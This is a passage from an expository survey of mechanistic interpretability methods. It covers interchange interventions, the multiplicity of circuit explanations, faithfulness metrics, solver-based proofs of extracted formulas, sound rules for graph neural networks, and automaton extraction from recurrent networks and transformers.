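2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace that value with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the computation continue and read the output.

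XOR is 0 for both the base input (1, 1) and the source input (0, 0). In the P–Q procedure, the base has P = 1 and Q = 0, so replacing Q with its source value of 1 changes the output to 1 ∧ 1 = 1. In the R–S procedure, R and S are 0 for both inputs, so replacing either with its source value has no effect. An analyst who suspects that a neuron in a trained network computes Q can replace that neuron's base value with its source value and check whether the network's output changes to 1.

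Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such exchanges in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a variable K of the algorithm that the analyst locates in a group of neurons G, and for *n* possible inputs,

IIA(K) = (1/*n*²) Σ_(b, s) 1{algorithm's output on b with K taken from s = network's output on b with G taken from s}

The sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a source s. XOR has 16 pairs. For larger problems, researchers use a random sample of pairs.

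A moderately high IIA may not show that the network computes the formula. Suppose the neuron that the analyst takes for Q has no effect on the output. The network then gives its normal answer for every base, whatever the source. The P–Q procedure predicts this answer in 11 of the 16 pairs, so the neuron has an IIA of 69%. Only the other five pairs, in which the exchange should change the output, can reveal the mistake.

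The output head of a concept network is easy to test by swapping concept values, because each concept has a known place. An analyst can give one node another node's value for *visited neighbour* and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. The extractor is harder to test because the analyst must first find where it stores intermediate results, such as the sets of connected nodes.

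### Many explanations for one small network

If a network passes every such test for some explanation, that explanation may still have rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes XOR perfectly. They tested two common ways of explaining a network:

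- **Circuit first.** Find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. Then assign a logic gate to each of its neurons so that the gates are consistent with the activations.
- **Algorithm first.** Choose an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, about 45,500 explanations in total. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted, and together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting mappings that a broader one already covered.

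The paper's appendix lists readings of one circuit in another XOR network that help to explain these numbers. One neuron's activation appears to be highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With a threshold of −0.003, the neuron is true for everything except (1, 1), so it computes ¬(A ∧ B). With a threshold of 0.321, it is true only for (0, 0), so it computes ¬(A ∨ B). A second neuron has the same ambiguity. In 12 of the circuit's 24 readings, one neuron computes ¬(A ∧ B) and the other ¬(A ∨ B), and in the other 12 they swap gates. The activations distinguish three cases, but a yes/no variable has only two values, so the analyst has to merge two of the cases. Rounding a concept at 0.5 involves the same kind of choice.

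Méloux and colleagues also compared this network with 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them fitted with perfect IIA. Two are ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)), which use the same neurons with true and false swapped. The other two compute XOR and then combine it with A ∨ B or its negation again, which doesn't change the result. If swapping the labels true and false doesn't count as a difference, all four describe the same basic procedure, and the last two add a redundant step.

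The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss, because A ∨ B fits each of two neurons perfectly and so gives two answers to where the network computes it. The raw totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ, but more than one explanation can still have a perfect score.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

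Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They acknowledge that such networks differ greatly from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

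### Accepting several explanations or narrowing them down

Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses. One is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This is reasonable for many purposes. The four XOR formulas all predict the same outputs, and each perfect mapping identifies a place where an exchange has the predicted effect. But taking this position means giving up the claim to have found *the* algorithm inside the network.

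Another response is to tighten the criteria. In these experiments, more than one explanation remained even after selecting for simplicity and sparsity. Méloux and colleagues also question why a completely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with evidence that any omitted part has no causal role.

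The remaining option is to combine several kinds of evidence, as cognitive neuroscientists do, and to trust an explanation more if it passes different tests. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is attainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

### How flexible the mapping may be

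The XOR search looked for variables in whole neurons, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a reversible function φ that converts the network's hidden state into new coordinates. The researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates between the hidden states for two inputs, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ so that the outputs match those of the proposed algorithm as often as possible. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations.

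Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if φ can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, with perfect IIA, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Each layer keeps different inputs apart.
- Each layer has some state that leads to any given output.
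- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

This is roughly because each input has its own hidden state, so φ can work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs involved and return a hidden state from which the network produces the required answer. φ then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is also a practical problem. In one task, the model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to answer "Juana". With a sufficiently complex φ, they reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

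When the test sentences contained names absent from φ's training data, IIA was low, as one would expect if φ had memorised cases. In a smaller task, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of φ for an algorithm that starts by copying the first input, apparently because φ was not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that training will find it. With linear maps, IIA roughly followed the model's progress on the task. This makes linear maps seem more trustworthy, but the researchers say they cannot justify that intuition formally. They recommend deciding case by case how complex to let φ be.

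Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this choice part of the definition. In their account, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. They illustrate the issue with two circuits for the question whether two pairs are alike in being "same" or "different":

- The two-step circuit computes B₁ = (A₁ = A₂) and B₂ = (A₃ = A₄), then outputs whether B₁ = B₂.
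- The one-step circuit computes the whole answer D₂ directly from the four inputs and outputs it. It also computes D₁ = (A₁ = A₂), but nothing uses the result.

A reversible translation, with B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = (D₁ = D₂), turns the one-step circuit into the two-step one. But changing B₁ in the one-step circuit then means fixing D₁ and also rewriting the rule for D₂, which is much more than exchanging a value. Whether the one-step circuit implements the two-step algorithm depends on whether we permit such operations. Geiger and colleagues argue that prediction and generalisation are the best guides to deciding this. Testing φ on new names is a simple application of that idea. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where a network represents each variable.

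Restricting φ to linear maps does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately constructs a case from two directions that a language model can have, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two directions so that exchanging "gender" changes "is" to "are", although English grammar does not connect gender with verb number and there is no reason for a competent model to do so. This mapping passed the interchange test.

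Their other case tests an idea that researchers had considered plausible, that a model might add two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a two-dimensional part of the hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B where such exchanges worked. But when they deleted that part, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1%. The model therefore seems to barely use the supposed carry variable, though a network can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. An explanation should pass both tests: exchanging the variable should change the output as predicted, and deleting it should damage the computation.

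### When a faithfulness score favours the worse circuit

Researchers usually compare candidate circuits by faithfulness, a score of how well a circuit preserves the model's outputs when they replace the signals outside it with signals from another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts, or zeros. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score favours the circuit that better reproduces the model's behaviour.

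They compared pairs of circuits of equal size on two measures. Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, measured by negative KL divergence. Behaviour was the share of cases in which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. For one task, behaviour was instead the share of cases in which the circuit's answer was acceptable. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the worse behaviour score.

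To test the score separately from the search, Geng and colleagues first made candidates by swapping random parts of published circuits for other parts. On four tasks with pretrained language models, resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs. Using zeros as the replacement signal instead of resampling raised the share from 4.4% to 53.4% on a task that requires a later year than the one given.

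They then compared circuits found by four automated methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, ACDC removes connections after testing their effect, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table covers the same four tasks. "Loss" is how many percentage points worse the favoured circuit's behaviour is in misranked pairs.

| Method | Misranked, resampling (%) | Loss | Misranked, zeros (%) | Loss |
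|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 1.82 | 44.1 | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 1.10 | 37.6 | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.87 | 39.9 | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 1.96 | 42.9 | 11.75 |

The losses with resampling are small, equivalent to at most about two prompts in 100, so chance probably explains some of these misrankings. Some disagreement is also expected because faithfulness compares whole distributions, while the behaviour measure usually compares only the chosen answers. But among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked with resampling had larger losses, of at least five points.

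Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to the replacement signals, which make a circuit work under unfamiliar conditions. They selected 100 pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and restored some of the full model's own signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the replacements contributed to these errors. The 96% is not an estimate for misranked pairs in general, because they selected the pairs and tried up to 50 restorations for each.

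The behaviour measure has the same weakness, since it also relies on replaced signals. On a task that involved completing Python documentation, the published circuit gave the full model's answer in only 34% of cases. A circuit can therefore rank higher on both measures and still poorly describe what the intact model does.

Testing a formula over concepts can involve giving the output head a combination of concepts that cannot occur, such as a visited node without a visited neighbour in a graph with self-edges. This reveals more about the function the head computes, but may reveal little about how the head works on real graphs.

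### A test with four conditions

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard than accuracy alone. The models they studied receive a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others. For each model, the researchers looked for a simple rule that reproduces its predictions:

- **TabPFNv2:** each labelled row votes for its own class, weighted by the attention it receives in layer 9 of the network.
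- **TabICLv2:** average the internal vectors of the labelled rows in each class, then choose the class with the nearest average.
- **Mitra:** a weighted vote, as for TabPFNv2.

They call a rule faithful if it meets four conditions. Its probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or higher, and its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's. Its individual decisions must agree with the model's with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. The rule must also still hold under an intervention that keeps only the components it names.

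Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from independent choices with the same class frequencies, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Fidelity scores are inflated when a network gives nearly every input the same answer. Kappa corrects for this by accounting for the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common classes, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If the rule and the network each assign 95% of inputs to the same class, independent choices would agree in 90.5% of cases, and that level of agreement gives a kappa of 0.

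TabPFNv2's rule met all the conditions on 40 of 49 datasets, and TabICLv2's did on 43. Mitra's rule had a correlation of 0.89 but missed the standard because it was 4.5 points less accurate than the model. In the comparison over all 49 datasets, however, TabPFNv2's rule was 5.0 points less accurate than its model, so the researchers may have been too strict with Mitra or too lenient with TabPFNv2. They seem to have judged Mitra by its average and TabPFNv2 by the number of datasets on which it passed.

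The main intervention on TabPFNv2 also differs from the fourth condition. Making the attention in layer 9 uniform lowered accuracy from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. This is strong evidence that the model needs this attention pattern, but not that the pattern is enough by itself. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes.

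The three models have almost the same average accuracy, between 85.4% and 86.4%, but need different rules. Applying the nearest-average rule to TabPFNv2's internal vectors lowered accuracy by 33 points, and applying the vote to TabICLv2 lowered it by 40. Biloš and colleagues nevertheless present their rules as descriptions of how the models behave and state that they "are not claims about internal computation."

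The formulas for graph algorithms easily meet the accuracy condition. A yes/no formula has no probabilities to correlate, but an analyst could calculate kappa from the decisions of the formula and the network.

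## Proving a formula correct or finding a counterexample

Some tests are more conclusive than an average score because they either prove that a formula makes no errors on a whole class of inputs or find an input on which it fails.

### Querying the output head

An output head with *k* concepts has only 2^*k* true/false inputs. For colouring, an analyst can feed the head all 128 combinations and compare each output with the extracted formulas. This takes almost no computing time and requires no data or labels. If every output matches, the formulas and the head agree on all true/false inputs, including those that never occurred in training.

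In Georgiev and colleagues' results, one run's formula for colour 2 contains an error that affects only nodes with priority that see colour 4 but not colours 1, 2 or 3. The results don't show whether the head makes the same error or whether the error arose when the software fitted the formula to the labels. Only S₅ can vary among these nodes, so two queries to the head, one for each value, would settle the question.

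The number of queries doubles with every added concept. The 27 concepts of the Sudoku test have about 134 million combinations, which is few enough to check on a small head, but the 112 bird attributes have far too many.

A perfect match still leaves intermediate values untested. In normal use, the colouring network's head never receives an exact 0 or 1, only values in between. Suppose a head for breadth-first search marks a node as visited when

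10V + 10N − 5 > 0

The left side is −5, 5, 5 and 15 on the four true/false combinations, so the head matches V ∨ N on all of them. But if both concepts have the value 0.3, the left side is 1 and the head marks the node as visited, while the formula gives false because both values round to false.

If every concept value lies within ε of 0 or 1, the head and the formula agree whenever ε is below 0.25. When both concepts are false, the worst case is V = N = ε, and 20ε − 5 is negative for ε below 0.25. When only one concept is true, the worst case gives 10(1 − ε) − 5, which is positive for ε below 0.5. A head with hidden layers needs a more elaborate calculation, because its worst case may lie inside the permitted range rather than at its ends.

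The concept extractor also remains untested.

### Comparing a formula with the correct rule

When the reference rule is known, a satisfiability solver can compare it with the extracted formula. The solver either finds an assignment that makes a statement true or proves that there is none. Let F be the extracted formula, R the correct rule and K the known constraints between concepts. The analyst gives the solver the statement

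(F ⊕ R) ∧ K

where ⊕ is XOR, so F ⊕ R is true exactly when the formula and the rule differ. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, F and R agree on every combination that K permits, and since the statement doesn't mention the size of the graph, the result holds for graphs of any size.

Take the formula for "not visited" in breadth-first search. The extracted version is ¬V ∧ ¬N, and the correct rule for graphs with self-edges is ¬N. If N is true, both are false, so any difference requires N to be false. The rule is then true, and the formula differs from it only if V is true. Without constraints, the solver returns this one solution:

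V = true, N = false

Self-edges make this combination unreachable, so the analyst adds the constraint ¬V ∨ N. The solver then reports that no solution exists, which proves the formula correct for these graphs.

The proof depends on correct constraints. If K lacks a true constraint, the solver may return combinations that cannot occur, and the analyst has to rule them out by hand. A false constraint is worse, because it can hide a real error. For example, if the analyst kept ¬V ∨ N for graphs without self-edges, the solver would prove that N is equivalent to V ∨ N, although N fails at the starting node. The analyst therefore needs to justify each constraint from the definitions of the concepts and the algorithm.

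A solver can also check whether the formulas for different classes put every combination in exactly one class, by searching for a combination that satisfies two of the formulas or none. For Kruskal's algorithm, this search would immediately find the combination that belongs to no class under most of the extracted formulas.

In the worst case, the work still doubles with each added concept, and no known method avoids exponential growth for all formulas. Solvers often do much better because one step can exclude many combinations. In the example above, setting N to true covered both values of V at once. However, the solver needs a known rule to compare the formula with, and it does not examine the network. A proof that F equals R supports a claim about what the head computes only when combined with queries to the head.

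### Rules that hold on every dataset

A check covers the extractor only if the rule is about the raw input. Researchers have studied such rules for networks that take an incomplete knowledge graph (a collection of facts such as "Ana advises Ben") and predict the missing facts. A rule such as R(*x*, *y*) → S(*x*, *y*) means that whenever relation R holds between two things, S does too.

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, define a rule *r* as sound for a network 𝒩 if

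T_r(D) ⊆ T_𝒩(D) for every dataset D

Here T_r(D) is the set of facts that the rule derives from D, and T_𝒩(D) is the set that the network predicts. The network must predict every fact that the rule derives, and it may predict others.

If adding facts can never lower a prediction's score, testing a rule on the smallest datasets it applies to is enough, even though it applies to infinitely many. For the rule above, the first test gives the network only the fact R(*a*, *b*) and checks that it predicts S(*a*, *b*). The second gives it only R(*a*, *a*) and checks that it predicts S(*a*, *a*). Every dataset to which the rule applies contains one of these two cases under other names, and its remaining facts cannot lower the score. A rule with *v* variables requires at most *v*^*v* such tests, or 27 for three variables.

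In many networks, added facts can lower a score. R-GCN, a common graph network for this task, adds up messages from neighbours using weights that may be negative. Morris and colleagues look for outputs they call unbounded, whose scores can be lowered without limit by adding neighbours. Suppose the conditions of a rule give a fact a score of 3, the network predicts facts with a score of at least 1, and each added neighbour lowers the score by 0.2. After 11 additions the score is 0.8, so the network no longer predicts the fact, but the rule still derives it because its conditions still hold. This construction gives a counterexample to every rule that concludes a fact of that type.

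Morris and colleagues trained two-layer R-GCNs on standard benchmarks and on datasets that they had extended with the consequences of known rules. All outputs of the normally trained networks were unbounded, so none of these networks had any sound rules. One dataset contained very many consequences of rules like R(*x*, *y*) → S(*x*, *y*), to make the rules as easy to learn as possible. The network reached 99.66% accuracy on this dataset but still had no sound rules.

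This result is proved, but soundness is a demanding standard because a counterexample may need far more neighbours than any real graph has. An unsound rule can therefore still match the network on all realistic data. The result also covers only rules without negation, so a rule with suitable exceptions might be sound. The original R-GCN design allows each sum to be divided by the number of neighbours. Morris and colleagues left this step out, and its omission gives a large number of added neighbours much more influence.

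They then changed the training to set every negative weight to zero after each step, which guarantees that added facts never lower a score. In milder versions, they set only the smallest weights to zero, until more than a chosen share of the outputs had this guarantee. The table shows the results on a dataset built from simple rules and from rules with an exception, such as "R(*x*, *y*) and not S(*y*, *z*) → T(*x*, *y*)". The last column covers only the simple rules.

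| Training | Accuracy (%) | Simple rules that are sound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0 | 0 |
| Guarantee for more than 0% of outputs | 79.5 | 0 |
| Guarantee for more than 25% | 71.1 | 8 |
| Guarantee for more than 50% | 69.6 | 30 |
| No negative weights | 66.9 | 52 |

Accuracy falls because a network without negative weights cannot learn the exceptions. When the data contained no exceptions, the trade-off mostly disappeared. On a dataset built from symmetry rules, R(*x*, *y*) → R(*y*, *x*), removing the negative weights raised accuracy from 98.95% to 100% and made all the known rules sound. The restricted networks also had higher test accuracy on all three standard benchmarks, including 91.9% compared with 60.4% on NELLv1. Morris and colleagues attribute these differences to a shortage of validation data for setting the prediction threshold, so they are weak evidence that the restriction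 helps.

The number of candidate rules limits the search. For datasets with many types of facts, Morris and colleagues checked only rules with a single condition.

### Averaging and absurd rules

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, extended the approach to networks in which each node averages its neighbours' messages. They again excluded negative weights, but averaging can still lower a score when neighbours are added. For example, a single neighbour with the value 1 gives an average of 1, and adding 999 neighbours with the value 0 lowers the average to 0.001.

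This limits which rules can be sound. Suppose "whoever advises a graduate student is a professor" is sound for such a network. The network must then predict "professor" for the adviser, no matter how many people with no known properties the adviser also advises. As their number grows, the graduate student's influence on the average approaches zero, so the simpler rule "whoever advises anyone is a professor" must also be sound. Morris and Horrocks proved that, for a broad family of rules without negation, each sound rule follows from sound rules that use only a node's own properties and the types of its edges.

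Testing one of these simple rules takes a single run. The dataset consists of a node with the listed properties and one neighbour without properties for each listed type of edge, and the rule is sound exactly if the network predicts its conclusion. With *p* properties and *r* edge types there are

*p* · 2^(*p* + *r*)

possible rules. For 11 properties and 4 edge types this gives 360,448, the number that Morris and Horrocks report for their WordNet datasets, although their printed formula has a product in the exponent. They could check all of these, but on two larger benchmarks they had to stop at rules with one or two conditions.

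A sound rule is true of the network but may be false of the world. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, the network had a test accuracy of 91.5%, yet one of its sound rules was that everything is a publication. Checking the rules for soundness therefore exposed a defect that the accuracy figure did not show. Morris and Horrocks attribute this rule to publications in LUBM having no incoming edges. In a network without negative weights, a node with no properties and no incoming edges gets the lowest possible score, so if the network classifies such a node as a publication, it must classify every other node as one too. Networks trained on LUBM had two such unconditional rules on average, and those trained on the benchmark FB237v1 had 29.

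On the symmetry dataset, the averaging networks and the networks that summed their messages both reached 100% test accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the two designs. All the symmetry rules were sound for the summing networks, which means these networks follow the rules on every dataset. The averaging networks had a mean of only 0.4 sound rules, because the simple form cannot express R(*x*, *y*) → R(*y*, *x*).

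For a single prediction, Morris and Horrocks can always construct a sound rule by listing everything within the network's reach, including the exact number of neighbours. On LUBM, such rules had an average of 25 conditions. Trying the simple rules first reduced the average to 11.

### Automata with counterexamples

For networks that read sequences, the extracted description is often a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that accepts or rejects a string depending on the state it is in after reading the string. A recurrent network also updates its state after each symbol, but that state is a vector of real numbers.

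Researchers had extracted automata from such networks since the 1990s, usually by dividing the vectors into groups in advance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used L*, a learning algorithm from 1987 that improves an automaton through counterexamples. Their method works as follows:

1. L* runs chosen strings through the network, records which ones it accepts, and proposes an automaton.
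2. The method builds a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's internal vectors, starting with a single group.
3. When the two automata conflict, the method runs the strings in question through the network. If the proposal from L* is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample and L* revises the automaton. Otherwise, the method splits one of the groups.
4. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

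Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. If the two automata agree at the end, that does not prove they match the network, since both can differ from it in the same way. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, the method recovered the exact language the network was trained on. In one other case, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

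The counterexamples were most useful for a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but extraction found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Each took under four seconds to find, while random sampling produced no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Extraction did not produce a usable automaton for this network, though. After about three minutes it had one with 134 states, which agreed with the network on the training strings about as often as chance. Extraction can finish in seconds when a network has learned a simple language, but when the network has learned something more complicated, it tends to find errors early and then run out of time.

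Finite automata cannot track brackets nested to any depth, and many newer networks are transformers, which have no state that they update symbol by symbol. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, address both problems. They represent nested strings as trees and use only the network's yes/no answers. Instead of searching the internal vectors for counterexamples, they draw random trees. Before accepting the automaton at the *i*-th check, the method must find no disagreement among

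*n*(*i*) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

trees. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 369 trees at the first check and 993 at the tenth. The probability of accepting an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of trees is then at most 5%. Like the rule of three, this guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the trees come, and an error rarer than 1% can remain.

An earlier method for nested strings counted every badly formed string as rejected without running the network on it. The method of da Silva and Yovine runs the network on these strings too. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the earlier method produced a tree automaton with 2 states, while theirs produced one with 53 because it also described what the network does with unbalanced strings. A single unbalanced string that the network accepts proves that the network has not learned the language. Finding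 no such string is much weaker evidence that it has, since the search may have missed one.

Such methods are far from producing proofs for language models in practical use. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) presents a formal conversion from the type of transformer used in language models to automata with numerical weights, but concludes that verifying practical models this way has not yet been achieved.

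### Checking every step of a discrete network

In Georgiev and colleagues' network, each node passes a vector of real numbers from one step to the next, so there is no finite list of situations to test. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova replace these vectors with a fixed set of states. They emphasise that this makes it possible to prove a learned algorithm correct for any test data, which their perfect scores on large graphs could not do.

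In a simplified version of breadth-first search, for example, a node is either visited or unvisited, and the message it receives either comes from a visited neighbour or doesn't, which makes four cases. If the network selects messages correctly and gives the right new state in all four, any single step is correct on every graph. Since the search starts in the correct state, the states remain correct after any number of steps. In general, with *s* states and *m* possible messages, there are *s* · *m* cases to check, however large the graph.

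The main limitation is that the network must have this design from the start and be trained with the algorithm's intermediate states as labels, so the method cannot certify a network already in use. A proof about the individual steps also would not cover the decision to stop, which these networks did not learn.

Papazov and colleagues discretise a network after training by extracting a finite-state machine, then verify that the machine agrees exactly with the target algorithm. This guarantee extends to the network only under additional assumptions, which they call graph stability and bounded leakage.

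A network can fail even when the machine extracted from it is correct, because small errors can build up in the network. Suppose that at each step a network puts 99.9% of its weight on the right transition and 0.1% on a wrong one. Choosing the transition with the most weight gives a correct machine. But if the network carries the errors forward, the weight on the correct path after 5,000 steps is only 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. The networks that Papazov and colleagues trained added 5,000-digit numbers correctly, so their errors cannot have built up in this way at that length. Ruling out such a buildup for longer numbers requires a bound on the errors.
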